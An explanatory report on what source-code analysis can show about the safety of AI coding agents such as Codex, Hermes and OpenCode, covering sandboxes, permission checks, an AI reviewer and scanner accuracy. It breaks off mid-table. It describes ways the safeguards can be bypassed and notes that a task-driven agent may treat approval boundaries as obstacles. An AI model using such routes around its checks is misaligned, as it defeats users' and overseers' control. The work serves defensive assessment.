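# What source-code analysis can and cannot show about the safety of deployed AI agents

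## What an AI agent consists of and how its source code is assessed

An AI agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it act through tools such as a shell, a browser or a file editor. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer starts one on a laptop and describes a task, and the agent reads files, runs commands and changes code until the task is done. Because some of those commands could be harmful, people want to compare agents for safety before installing them. Many agents have public source code, so one easy way to compare them is to check the code for a step that requires the user's approval before a risky command runs, or for a mechanism that limits what the command can access.

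Source-code analysis means assessing an agent by reading or scanning its code and documentation without running it. The main alternative is a behavioural test, in which an evaluator runs the agent on set tasks and records what it does. How much an evaluator can learn from the code depends on how much of the agent is in the code. Most of the evidence on that question concerns coding agents and general assistants that run on a user's machine, and it is less certain to apply to agents that a company hosts entirely on its own servers.

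### Model and harness

A language model by itself cannot open a file. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*:

*y* = LM<sub>m</sub>(*c*)

The context is the text the model receives, sometimes with images or video, and the subscript *m* identifies the model. The function returns an output and stops. Other software, called the harness, keeps a record between calls, carries out commands and determines when to finish. The harness is everything in an agent except the model, including its loop, tools, prompts, permission checks and isolation. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction, describing Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

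Some researchers write "scaffold" where others write "harness", and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts the choice of model and its sampling settings as part of the harness. The narrower sense, which excludes them, is more useful for judging safety from code. A provider or a user can switch the model without changing the code, and a definition that combines the two hides the change.

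### One request from start to finish

When a developer types "fix this failing test", the harness first assembles a context from the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's maker), a description of each available tool, any instruction file it finds in the project, and the request itself. It then sends the context to the model, which for most commercial agents runs on the provider's servers. Codex CLI sends the context in ordinary web requests, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

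The model returns text, in this case a tool call, which is a structured line that names the shell tool and gives it a command to run the test. Nothing has happened on the developer's machine yet. The harness then applies its permission check, the code that decides whether to allow a proposed action, refuse it or ask the user. The check may allow a test run without asking, but might ask the user before a command deletes a directory. If the check allows the command, the harness executes it, perhaps inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system, a container or a virtual machine to limit what a running process can reach.

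The test fails again and prints an error. The harness adds that output to the context and calls the model a second time. The model may respond with a call to read the faulty file, then one to edit it, then one to rerun the test. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar bug fix with several file reads, three test runs and the repair of a formatting error. The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

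OpenAI notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each call lengthens the context. Every model has a maximum context length, so the harness must eventually shorten or summarise the history. The code that does this determines which earlier instructions the model still receives.

The basic cycle needs very little code. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline, implements it in roughly 100 lines with a single shell tool, while the Codex source has about 1.1 million lines. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, found that most of the extra code in commercial products serves safety, user experience, extensions and connections to other software.

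The harness is a sensible place to look for safety because the model in this cycle produces only text, and every effect on the user's machine has to pass through harness code first. This control is coarse, though, because once the harness lets a shell command start, only a sandbox can limit what the command does.

### Five things that fix behaviour

Whether the developer's test gets fixed, and what else happens on the way, depends on five things besides the task.

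| Symbol | What it stands for | Example | What public code shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | Harness code | The loop, the tools, the permission check | All of it, for one version |
| *m* | The model | The system that answers the harness's calls | At most the name the harness asks for |
| *s* | Settings delivered from the provider's servers | Prompts, feature switches | At most a fallback copy |
| *u* | User or administrator configuration | Which commands run without a question | The defaults |
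| *e* | The environment | Project files, operating system, network, web pages | Nothing about a particular user's |

The agent's behaviour can then be written as

P(actions | task, *h*, *m*, *s*, *u*, *e*)

The expression is the probability that the agent takes a particular sequence of actions, given the task and all five components. It has to be a probability because models normally sample their output, so the same agent can do different things on two runs of the same task.

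The components are easy to confuse in practice. The harness calls the model, *m*, by a model identifier, the name software uses to request a model from a provider, and the same name may not always return the same system. OpenHands, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent, three of the open-source agents that Barbaste and colleagues read, can each run on more than a hundred models. The same study found that Codex downloads its working prompts, *s*, as data from a remote address, with a bundled copy in case the download fails, so the prompts in the repository may not be the ones in use. Configuration, *u*, may come from someone other than the user, since a company can impose settings on its employees' machines. An instruction file in a project counts as configuration if the user wrote it, but as environment if it came with a repository the user downloaded.

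A reader who has only the code knows *h* and the default values of *u*. Leaving even the defaults aside, the rules of probability give what such a reader is entitled to believe:

P(actions | task, *h*) = Σ P(actions | task, *h*, *m*, *s*, *u*, *e*) × P(*m*, *s*, *u*, *e* | task, *h*)

The sum covers every combination of model, settings, configuration and environment with which the code might run, weighted by how likely each combination is. The code does not show those weights or how a given model responds in each case. Code alone can settle the total in one kind of case, when the harness makes an action impossible under every combination and every term is therefore zero. A harness with no shell, no network tool and no means of adding either cannot send an email, whatever model it calls. Few agents of practical interest are this restricted, because a shell is what makes them useful, and even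 the 100-line baseline has one.

An assessment goes out of date through version drift, which is any change to one of a deployed agent's five components after the date of the assessment. A release change is version drift that comes from new harness code, so it alters *h* and leaves a record that anyone can read. A server-side change alters *m* or *s* on the provider's servers, with no new code on the user's machine.

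### How a source-code study proceeds

The two most careful studies using this method were published in 2026. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold*, published in April, compared 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions. A study by Barbaste and colleagues, published in July, compared 11 agents across seven subsystems. Six agents appear in both: Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, OpenHands, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent.

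Studies of agent source code begin by choosing which systems to examine. Rombaut gathered 22 candidates from benchmark leaderboards, popular GitHub projects and earlier surveys, and kept those that were built for software engineering, had readable source code and did not nearly duplicate another candidate. The source-code requirement ruled out Claude Code, which Anthropic ships in compiled form. Barbaste and colleagues chose agents that differed in design philosophy, maturity and market position. They included Claude Code, using a copy of its source that had circulated publicly since March 2026. They also included an outlier, OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people reach through messaging apps and that hands coding tasks to other agents. Where OpenClaw affects a count, they give the figure with and without it. Neither sample is random, so a finding that nine of eleven agents have some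 feature would apply only to those eleven.

Next, the analyst chooses which version of the code to study. Programmers store code as a series of commits, each a recorded state of the whole project with its own identifier. A snapshot is the agent's code at one identified release or commit. Without a snapshot, two people who read "the Codex source" a week apart may be reading different code, so they can disagree and both be right. Rombaut studied each agent at a specific commit because several were changing as he read them.

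The analyst then chooses dimensions, which are the questions to ask about every agent. Rombaut took six from the existing literature and tried them on Aider and OpenHands, chosen because they differ so much. The trial added three more, and he later split out another three that varied independently. One of the twelve is what controls the loop. In Aider, the user selects the files and the model has no tools to call, whereas in nine of the 13 agents the model's output determines which tool runs next. Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into the agent loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, coordination of several agents, and extensions.

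Both studies are about architecture in general. Only one of Rombaut's dimensions, where the agent executes commands, directly concerns protecting the user's machine, and safety is one of the seven subsystems in the July study. A safety comparison could use the same method but would need more detailed questions.

Reading the source code combines tracing function calls with searching the text, often using a tool named grep. Rombaut traced the chain of function calls outward from each agent's main loop. For every finding, he recorded what the code does, how he classified it, and the file and line where he saw it. He used AI coding assistants to navigate the code and checked what they reported against the source. Barbaste and colleagues searched roughly four million lines in three programming languages for any import of a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, and found none in the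 software that runs the agents. Text search is well suited to negative findings like this because it covers all the code, but it can find only what appears there as text. This search did not trace plugins that a program loads while running.

Finally, the analyst fills in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each dimension. The number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do, because an agent with a single shell tool can do as much as one with separate tools for running commands, tests and style checks. Rombaut therefore counted tools in two ways, by how many an agent registers (from none to 37) and by what they can do. Entries in the safety columns can also be misleading. A "yes" under "sandbox" could mean isolation that is on for everyone or isolation that a user must find and enable, so the July study's table marks Claude Code's sandbox as opt-in.

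### Claims about structure and claims about behaviour

The method is popular partly because reading code takes much less effort than testing agents. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that running all their agents on a shared set of tasks would have taken an order of magnitude more effort than the whole paper. A second reader can check the same line in the same commit, whereas nobody can check a remembered session this way. Anyone can also read public code without the permission, or even the knowledge, of the company that wrote it.

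Reading the code also has a scientific benefit because it isolates the harness, whereas comparisons of running agents often change *h* and *m* together. Rombaut cites an earlier study that compared OpenHands running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Prometheus, another coding agent, running on DeepSeek-V3. Any difference could have come from either the harness or the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues for describing and auditing the harness directly, citing evidence that changing it alters what a fixed model can do.

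Source-code analysis can support claims about structure, such as "this harness contains a permission check, and shell commands pass through it". Reading the code can settle whether such a claim is true of *h*. "This agent will not delete files its user wanted to keep" is a claim about behaviour, which concerns the full probability above, including all five components. Both studies limit themselves to structural claims. Rombaut says that his taxonomy covers "architectural capability, not observed runtime behavior". Barbaste and colleagues did not benchmark or rank the agents, and they write of the eleven systems that "we claim to know how they are structured".

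Anyone who uses such a table to rank agents by safety must also assume that the other four components are either alike across the agents or unimportant. A single setting is enough to make that assumption false. For example, Gemini CLI has one mode that asks the user about each tool call and another that approves every call automatically. The code for asking is present in both modes, and *u* determines whether it runs.

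## What source code can establish about an agent's safety

Some structural claims are more useful than others to someone deciding whether to install an agent. The strongest is that software outside the model makes some harmful action impossible, because this holds whatever the model outputs. A claim about a default setting is weaker, and a claim that the code contains a safeguard somewhere, or that it lacks something, is weaker still.

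| Claim | Example | How it can mislead when the reading is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | Codex's sandbox blocks writes outside the project folder | The sandbox is off, or the action takes a route around it |
| Default setting | Codex starts with network access off | A user or employer has changed the setting |
| Presence of a mechanism | The repository contains a permission check | The check does not cover the command that matters |
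| Absence of a mechanism | The repository contains no sandbox | An extension or the user's own setup supplies one |

### How an enforced limit works

Suppose a sandbox lets a running command perform only the actions in a set *A*. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives the defaults as no network access and a sandbox that typically confines the agent to the workspace, the folder it is working in. For any action *a* outside *A*,

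P(*a* | task, *h*, *m*, *s*, *u*, *e*) = 0

for every model, every server setting and every environment, as long as the configuration *u* keeps the sandbox on. A less careful model does not raise this probability, and neither does a malicious instruction on a web page.

The code doesn't show how likely the agent is to take each action in *A*, and some of those actions can do a lot of damage. An agent that can write to the workspace can repair the failing test, but it can also delete all of the developer's uncommitted work. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex keeps the `.git` folder, where Git stores committed work, read-only even when the folder around it is writable. This limit protects the project's local history whichever model Codex runs, but whether uncommitted work survives depends on what the model does.

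The same study also found that, on Linux, Codex's sandbox mounts the whole filesystem read-only and then opens chosen folders for writing. A sandboxed command can therefore still read files elsewhere on the disk. Its output goes into the context, which the harness sends to the model's provider, so a private file's contents could leave the machine even though the command had no network access. Limits on a process also don't control how its output is used later. If the agent writes a harmful line into a script and the developer runs that script the next day in an ordinary terminal, it runs outside the sandbox.

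For someone who has only the code, the limit gives an upper bound. In the sum over all possible configurations and environments, every term in which the limit is in force is zero for an action outside *A*. What remains is

P(*a* | task, *h*) ≤ P(the limit is not in force | task, *h*)

If the sandbox was off in one run in twenty and had no other weakness, a forbidden write could have happened in at most one run in twenty. This bound holds for any model, but the code does not show how often the sandbox was off.

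The limit is in force only when four conditions hold:

- **The check is on.** Codex has a setting named `danger-full-access` which, according to OpenAI, removes the filesystem and network boundaries. Nobody can tell from the repository how many people use it.
- **Every path to the action passes through the check.** Many agents can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose. An MCP server is a separate program, and a sandbox around shell commands does not automatically confine it.
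- **The check is correctly written.** Codex has three sandboxes, one each for Linux, macOS and Windows, built on different operating-system features. Someone who has verified the Linux version knows nothing yet about the other two, and both human readers and scanning tools make mistakes with code like this.
- **The deployed build contains the check.** OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has two permission engines in its repository. One allows most actions by default and the newer one denies them by default, so a reader who does not know which engine the installed program uses could report either policy.

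### One shell command in Codex

Barbaste and colleagues found four safety layers in the Codex release they read in July 2026: policy rules, hooks, a model reviewer named Guardian and the operating-system sandbox. After repairing the test, the agent might propose `git push`, which uploads the developer's commits to a shared server.

Policy rules match the beginning of a command and return one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbid. A rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. One rule quoted in the study allows `git status` and gives `git push` as an example it must not match. If that is the only rule, this layer makes no decision about `git push`. If an administrator adds a rule that forbids `git push`, that rule is a limit because no model takes part in the decision, but it applies only to the wording of the command.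 It would not match a command that runs a Python script which starts Git itself, because that command begins with `python`.

Hooks are outside programs that Codex runs at set moments, such as before a tool call, and they can block the action. The Codex repository shows when a hook would run, but the hook itself belongs to *u*. A hook that applies a fixed rule limits whatever the rule covers, while one that consults a language model depends on that model's judgement.

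OpenAI separates Codex's sandbox mode, which determines what it can technically do, from its approval policy, which determines when it must ask for permission. Under the default network setting, a `git push` to a remote server fails inside the sandbox regardless of the model's output, because the operating system enforces the restriction. Under the `on-request` approval policy, however, Codex can ask to run the command outside the sandbox.

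By default the user answers that request. A user can instead hand eligible requests to Guardian, which OpenAI's documentation calls Auto-review. OpenAI explains the separation of roles by the pressure on the main agent, whose job is to finish the task and which may treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Guardian is a separate Codex session that receives a compact version of the conversation and the exact action planned, compares them with a written policy, and returns a verdict in a fixed format. If the verdict is late or malformed, the harness refuses the action. A reader can confirm that refusal in the code, but not whether a valid verdict will be sensible:

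P(the push runs outside the sandbox) = P(the agent requests it) × P(Guardian approves it | the agent requests it)

This assumes that no other layer intervenes. Both factors describe a model's behaviour, and the code determines neither. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees, but this figure does not measure how many of the approved actions were harmful. Even the reviewer's instructions can vary between installations, since OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that companies and individual users can supply their own policy text.

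OpenAI states that Guardian does not review routine actions that the sandbox already allows, so it would not examine a command that deletes uncommitted files in the workspace. Once Guardian approves the push, the command runs outside the sandbox. With the reviewer on, Codex can therefore take the actions in *A* plus any that Guardian can be led to approve. A table that counted the sandbox and the reviewer as cumulative protections would obscure this. The reviewer replaces the user in deciding which commands may run outside the sandbox, so whether it makes the agent safer depends on whether it makes better decisions than the user would.

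### Default settings and the sandbox column

A default is the part of *u* that a new user gets without doing anything. Defaults are usually easy to find in the code, although they may depend on where the agent runs. For example, Codex uses the operating-system sandbox on a laptop but runs in OpenAI-managed containers in the cloud.

It is harder to establish whether the default is still in place. Codex combines settings from a company's device-management system, the machine, the user, the project folder and the command line. A company can also set managed requirements that prohibit some of those settings. If it does, it can read its own configuration to establish that the sandbox is on for its employees, but someone comparing agents from their public code cannot establish this for users in general.

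A yes/no column headed "sandbox" leaves out whether isolation is on by default, along with other details. Codex would get a yes, OpenCode and Pi would get a no, and Hermes could reasonably get either.

| Agent | A shell command in the project, by default | Built-in enforced limit | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Runs inside the sandbox | The sandbox boundary, unless someone approves an exit or turns it off | Built in |
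| OpenCode | Runs without a question | Only what the rules deny | None |
| Hermes, running locally | Runs after a check for dangerous patterns | Twelve forbidden patterns | Optional, through Docker or another backend |
| Pi | Runs with the user's own permissions | None on shell commands | Optional, through extensions |

OpenCode's default rule allows everything inside the project. OpenCode asks the user before it touches files outside the project, reads a `.env` file (where developers often keep passwords) or repeats the same call several times. It parses each shell command to work out which paths a file command would affect. Parsing also lets a user permanently approve `git commit` without approving every other Git command. But the check only covers the text of the command. If the agent runs a script from inside the project, and the script writes to the user's home directory, the command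 may contain no outside path for OpenCode to detect, and no sandbox stops the write. OpenCode's source does use the word "sandbox", but for a separate working copy of the project, so a text search for the word would wrongly suggest that OpenCode has a sandbox.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that also works through messaging apps, has about 642,000 lines of code and no built-in operating-system isolation. Its developers focused on rules and on scanning incoming text for malicious instructions. A user can turn approvals off with `--yolo`, but twelve patterns stay forbidden even then, including `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the disk, and commands that format a drive. Hermes reads the `--yolo` setting only once, when the program loads, so text injected later cannot switch it on. A reader can verify in the code that the twelve patterns are an enforced limit. The limit is very small,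 however, because *A* still contains every action that doesn't match one of them. For example, a script that deleted the same files one at a time would not match a pattern written for `rm -rf /`.

The same user could run Hermes in Docker, one of six environments where it can execute commands. Hermes then skips its check for dangerous commands, because the container is meant to protect the machine, unless the user has connected a folder from the host. So "sandbox: no" is correct for Hermes on a laptop with the local backend but wrong for the same code in a container.

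Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose. They write in the documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's built-in tools run with all the permissions of the person who started it. Its only built-in gate controls which projects may load extensions, skills and other configuration, and the developers describe it as "not a sandbox". Users can add an extension that isolates commands in a small virtual machine, and can build approval prompts from an example of about 80 lines.

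There is a good case for Pi's position, since users who know that nothing protects the machine may take more care than those who rely on a weak barrier. But many users will never add the extension, so they will have only the protection that the default provides. Source-code analysis cannot settle whether Pi's position is right, because that depends on what users do. It can show that the yes/no column may rank agents in the wrong order, since Pi inside a virtual machine confines its commands more tightly than Codex with `danger-full-access`.

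A reader also can't tell from a project's size whether it has built-in isolation. In April 2026, when Barbaste and colleagues had eight agents in their sample, the two largest were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems, and the pattern looked structural. It disappeared when they added Hermes and OpenCode, which are comparably large but have no built-in isolation.

### What the presence of a safeguard is worth

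In a much larger study, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) looked for safeguards in 157 open-source agents but traced each safeguard less closely. All the agents had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. Nearly half were coding agents, and the rest included personal assistants, research tools and agents that operate a browser. For each project, reviewers recorded what the agent could do, which controls the repository contained, what its tests covered, and where a risky chain of events looked possible.

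In 148 of the 157 projects, commands chosen by the model could change the machine the agent ran on. Of those 148, 137 had approval or authorisation controls, 98 had permission rules, and 103 had sandboxing or another form of isolation. The reviewers found no isolation in the other 45, about three in ten.

The approval category covers 137 projects, but not all of them check with the user before doing something dangerous. The category includes both Gemini CLI's confirmation prompts and the password-like token that Cherry Studio, a desktop assistant, requires for access to its local programming interface. That token keeps out unauthorized users, but it does not require the user's approval before the model's own command runs.

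Dai and colleagues also examined whether a control on one route covers the other routes to the same power. In 152 projects they found several overlapping routes, such as a shell tool, a file tool and a plug-in that can all change the same file. In 123, they recorded a chain in which an action the agent checks in interactive use might also be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic one. Their notes on HexStrike AI, a security-testing agent, describe an interface that gives access to the host's shell without a login or a matching sandbox. They present these chains as places that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities, so the counts show how often the condition about paths needs checking but not how often it fails.

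A tested check can be better evidence than an untested one, because someone has tried it on particular cases. For example, the repository of browser-use, a tool for browser agents, includes tests that a forbidden website stays blocked when login text in the address disguises it. Across the sample, 137 projects had ordinary software tests and 95 had tests aimed at security or safety. Only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks, in which an attacker uses text in a web page or file to redirect the agent. Among projects where the reviewers saw a route from untrusted text to a sensitive action, 97.8% had no tests for these attacks.

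Dai and colleagues recommend that every powerful route have a test that fails if someone removes the control. Such a test is worth looking for when assessing an agent from its code because it ties the safeguard to the action it is meant to stop, although it covers only the cases its author thought of.

The percentages deserve some caution because the team did not measure how often two reviewers would label the same project alike. People verified the evidence, which automated search and language-model summaries had helped to find. Small differences between categories may not mean much, but the gap between 137 projects with ordinary tests and eight with injection tests is too large to be explained by inconsistent labelling. The study also counts what is visible in a repository, and the team acknowledges that a visible safeguard may not work in use.

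### Searching for what is not there

The earlier text search for agent frameworks such as LangChain shows what a careful claim that something is absent from code requires, although the search did not concern safety. Barbaste and colleagues looked for imports of more than a dozen named frameworks, inspected every project's list of dependencies, and repeated the work three months later. Both times they found no framework in the code that runs the agents.

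Deciding what counted as "the code that runs the agents" took some judgement, because a purely mechanical search would have reported two cases that don't contradict the finding. Aider can install LlamaIndex, one of these frameworks, to answer questions about Aider's own manual. Hermes contains the word "LangChain", but only in instructions that teach the agent how other people use LangChain.

The search proves that the searched files, at those snapshots, contain no relevant import of the named frameworks, but it does not rule out a running agent that uses one. A Python program can load a module with the function `importlib.import_module`, which takes the module's name as ordinary text. The program can assemble that name while it runs or read it from a configuration file, so the line `import langchain` appears nowhere. Barbaste and colleagues say they spent several weeks looking for counterexamples,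 including dynamic imports. However, they list plug-ins loaded this way, internal forks and machine-translated builds as things they did not trace. They write that they "would be surprised, but not shocked" if somebody found a framework by one of those routes.

That gap is much larger for a question about safety than for one about frameworks. A developer has little reason to hide a framework, but agents are designed to take on new tools after installation. Eight of the eleven agents in the July study support MCP. OpenCode turns any function exported from a file in a folder named `.opencode/tool` into a tool the model can call, and a search of OpenCode's own repository would not find a tool that a user added this way. In 127 of the 157 projects that Dai and colleagues studied, extensions could give the agent powers that the original code did not include.

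The absence of a safeguard is uncertain for a similar reason. The finding that Hermes has no operating-system isolation is based on the absence of Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp and Bubblewrap from the part of the code that holds its tools. This is good evidence about Hermes itself, but it doesn't show whether a particular user runs Hermes in a container. The finding that Pi has no sandbox is firmer because its developers confirm it, but it too describes only the program as shipped.

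The absence of a tool can constrain an agent as strongly as an enforced limit if the harness has no way to load new tools. The harness in the earlier example cannot send an email because it has no shell or network tool and no way to add either. Anyone claiming that an agent lacks a dangerous ability should therefore first search for ways to add one, such as MCP clients, plug-in folders and calls to `importlib`, which are all visible in the source. If the harness has none of these or their equivalents, and no shell through which the model could install something itself, the tools listed in the snapshot are very probably the only ones.

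## How often code readers and scanning tools are wrong

The claims in the previous section all assume that someone has read the code correctly. A reader or a scanning tool can report a problem that isn't there, or miss one that is. Precision is the share of a tool's alerts that point to real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that it flags. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other, so a single published figure is little help in judging how far to trust a scan.

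### A scanner written for one agent

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two scanners on the personal assistant OpenClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers published 602 security advisories, which are notices describing a flaw, from 31 January to 15 May 2026. The team kept the 446 for which they could recover both the commit that fixed the flaw and the flawed JavaScript or TypeScript files.

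The scanners were Semgrep, which looks for patterns in the structure of code, and CodeQL, which turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. A CodeQL query can test, for example, whether a function that opens a file also calls one that checks the path. Both come with standard rules aimed mainly at conventional web and server software. The team studied the 229 advisories from before 1 April and wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries for the kinds of fault they found. They named the collection CLAWAUDIT, fixed its contents, and ran it once on the 217 later advisories. The split by date matters because a rule written after reading about a flaw is very likely to find that flaw.

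| Scanner | Later advisories detected with standard rules | With CLAWAUDIT added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

With their standard rules, the two scanners together detected only 68 of the 217, or 31.3%, so a clean report from both would have given little reason for confidence. One weak area was symbolic-link flaws, in which a file that appears to be inside the workspace leads somewhere else. Semgrep detected none of the 15 in the full set of advisories with its standard rules, and 13 with CLAWAUDIT.

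Recall on the later advisories was within four percentage points of recall on the earlier ones, so the rules were not just overfitted to the examples. But both groups come from the same codebase, and the team did not test the rules on another agent.

The recall figures are also generous, because a flaw counted as detected if the scanner raised any alert in a file that the fix had changed, even one about something else. The team chose this rule because fixes often move code around, which makes matching by line unreliable, but it tends to give higher recall to scanners that raise many alerts.

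*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), a study involving two of the same researchers, scored scanners in a similar way on C and C++ programs but also scanned repaired versions of the code. The 2026 release of CodeQL raised an alert on 20.7% of the vulnerable cases and 21.3% of the repaired ones, so an alert was almost no help in telling whether the known flaw was present. The OpenClaw benchmark has no repaired files, so nobody can tell from it how many of CodeQL's 163 detections were alerts about the actual flaw.

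### What 100 alerts are worth

To see what the rules would report in ordinary use, Zhang and colleagues ran them on the whole OpenClaw repository as of 5 June 2026, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files. Outside test files, Semgrep raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL raised 3,756. One reviewer inspected 25 alerts from each scanner and judged 3 of each 25 correct, a precision of 12%.

At that rate, an auditor with 100 alerts should expect about 12 to be correct. But the sample is small. With 3 correct out of 25, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 30%, so the 100 alerts might reasonably contain 4 to 30 correct ones. If the two scanners are equally precise, pooling their samples gives 6 correct out of 50 and narrows the range to roughly 6 to 24 per 100. At ten minutes each, checking 100 alerts would take about 17 hours, and checking every Semgrep alert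 would take more than 14 working weeks.

The true yield could be even lower. The reviewer counted an alert as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, which doesn't establish that an attacker could exploit the code. The team also spread the sample across the rules. Six narrow rules produced one correct alert each, while the rules that raised the most alerts produced no correct ones in the sample. If those rules make up a larger share of all alerts than of the sample, the overall precision is below 12%.

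One of the CodeQL queries illustrates how false alerts arise. It looks for code that builds a file path from a value an attacker might control, since a value such as `../../secrets` can lead out of the intended folder. The query can't determine who controls a value, so it treats variables with `user`, `input` or `filename` in their names as risky. It then checks whether the same function calls something like `realpath` or `startsWith`, which programmers use to check paths. If the developers put their check in a separate function with a different name, the query raises a false alert. It can also miss a real flaw, because an unrelated call to `startsWith` in the same function suppresses the alert.

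Alert counts are a poor way to rank agents. An agent with 3,000 alerts may be less safe than one with 1,000, or it may just have more code or more variables named `input`, which can trigger false alerts. A comparison would have to count only the alerts confirmed by inspection, and few published comparisons have the resources to inspect thousands for each agent.

A lack of alerts can also be misleading. Of the 104 standard CodeQL queries the team ran on the full repository, 21 had not finished after four hours. These included the query for command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run a command of their choosing, which is among the most important things to check in an agent with a shell. CLAWAUDIT's own queries finished in seconds or minutes because they look for a nearby check and don't trace data through the whole program. Tang and colleagues found a less obvious version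 of the same problem. All their Semgrep runs reported success, but in 79% of cases the logs contained parsing errors or timeouts.

### Flaws that have no visible form

Among the larger categories, CLAWAUDIT did worst on incomplete denylists. A denylist is a list of things a program refuses to do. Suppose a harness refuses any command that starts with `rm`, `dd` or `mkfs`, but its developers forgot `shred`, which overwrites a file so that nobody can recover it. Each line of the code works as written, so a scanner would find a list and a check that uses it, just as it would in a correct program. To notice the omission, someone has to know what the list is for and which commands can do that kind of damage.

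With CLAWAUDIT added, Semgrep detected 37.5% of the 16 advisories of this kind and CodeQL detected 50%. Some of those detections may have been alerts about other code in the same file. The code also does not show whether the twelve forbidden patterns in Hermes are the right ones.

Other flaws also depend on what the developers intended. A scanner may be unable to determine which strings are secret or which user is entitled to which session. Authorisation bypasses, the largest group with 77 advisories, are partly of this kind. CodeQL with CLAWAUDIT still detected about 80% of them, because OpenClaw's developers often put the intended check in a function with a recognisable name. A tool can check for such flaws when the code records what the developers intended.

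Rice's theorem also limits what any tool can determine from code. It states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes file F. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in an emulator with no disk access and then deletes F. The new program would delete F only if P stops. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

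Rice's theorem has limited practical bearing on agents. It rules out a single method that always gives a correct yes or no for every program, but an auditor needs an answer for only one program. A tool can also answer "don't know", or accept some false alerts so that it never misses a certain kind of flaw. Developers can avoid the question by running the program in a sandbox that has no access to F. CLAWAUDIT's errors have more ordinary causes, such as guessing from variable names. The theorem doesn't explain the missing denylist entry either, since even a perfect account of what the program does would not show what its developers meant to forbid.

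### Why a small benchmark flatters a tool

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) reports much better figures than CLAWAUDIT. It presents a scanner for agents written in Python that also reads configuration files, including those that connect an agent to outside tools. On the paper's own benchmark of 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, the scanner found 40 and raised 6 false alerts. It therefore caught 95% of the flaws (recall), and 87% of its alerts were real problems (precision).

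That precision is unlikely to carry over to a real repository, because people build benchmark samples around flaws and most real code has none. If *r* is the share of flawed functions that a tool flags, *f* the share of sound functions that it flags by mistake, and π the share of all functions that are flawed, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

Suppose a tool flags 90% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones. If half the functions in a benchmark are flawed, about 95% of its alerts are correct. In a repository where one function in 200 is flawed, only about 8% of the same tool's alerts are correct. This difference in how common flaws are could by itself produce a gap as large as the one between Agent Audit's 87% and CLAWAUDIT's 12%, although the two tools also differ in many other ways.

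Agent Audit's developers also assembled the benchmark, and the flaws they selected match what the tool was designed to find. Ten of the 42 are in MCP configuration files, and Semgrep detected none of those. Another 12 involve exposed passwords or keys, of which Semgrep found one. These are real risks and checking for them is useful, but the benchmark shows little about how well the tool finds flaws its developers didn't think of, because neither the rules nor the samples include them. The OpenClaw test is better evidence on this point, since its later flaws came from advisories that nobody had seen when the rules were written. In the Agent Audit results, the counts for Bandit, another scanner in the comparison, add up to 37 flaws instead of 42, with no explanation.

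Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, later ran Agent Audit on two full-sized projects and counted only flaws they could validate. Agent Audit found no such flaws in Langflow, a program for building agents. In Aider it found three, along with many false alerts, some of which were dummy keys in test files reported as exposed passwords. Lv and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, which found 11 validated flaws in Langflow and 8 in Aider, so they had a reason to choose conditions that suited it. Their standard was also stricter than the one in Agent Audit's own benchmark. Even allowing for both, finding 95% of the flaws in a benchmark but no validated flaws in Langflow is a large drop.

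### Three scanners on the same files

Scanners that are mostly right should mostly agree on the same input. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 agent skills from OpenClaw's public registry. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a particular job. Installing a skill changes what the agent can do, even though the skill isn't part of the harness.

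At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, slightly more than half. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, where 0 means they agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree. It was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners.

If all three scanners had been answering the question "is this skill safe?", at least one of them would have been wrong about 52% of the skills. But they look for different things:

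| Scanner | What it looks for | Share of all skills flagged | Share flagged among the 206 that the registry judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
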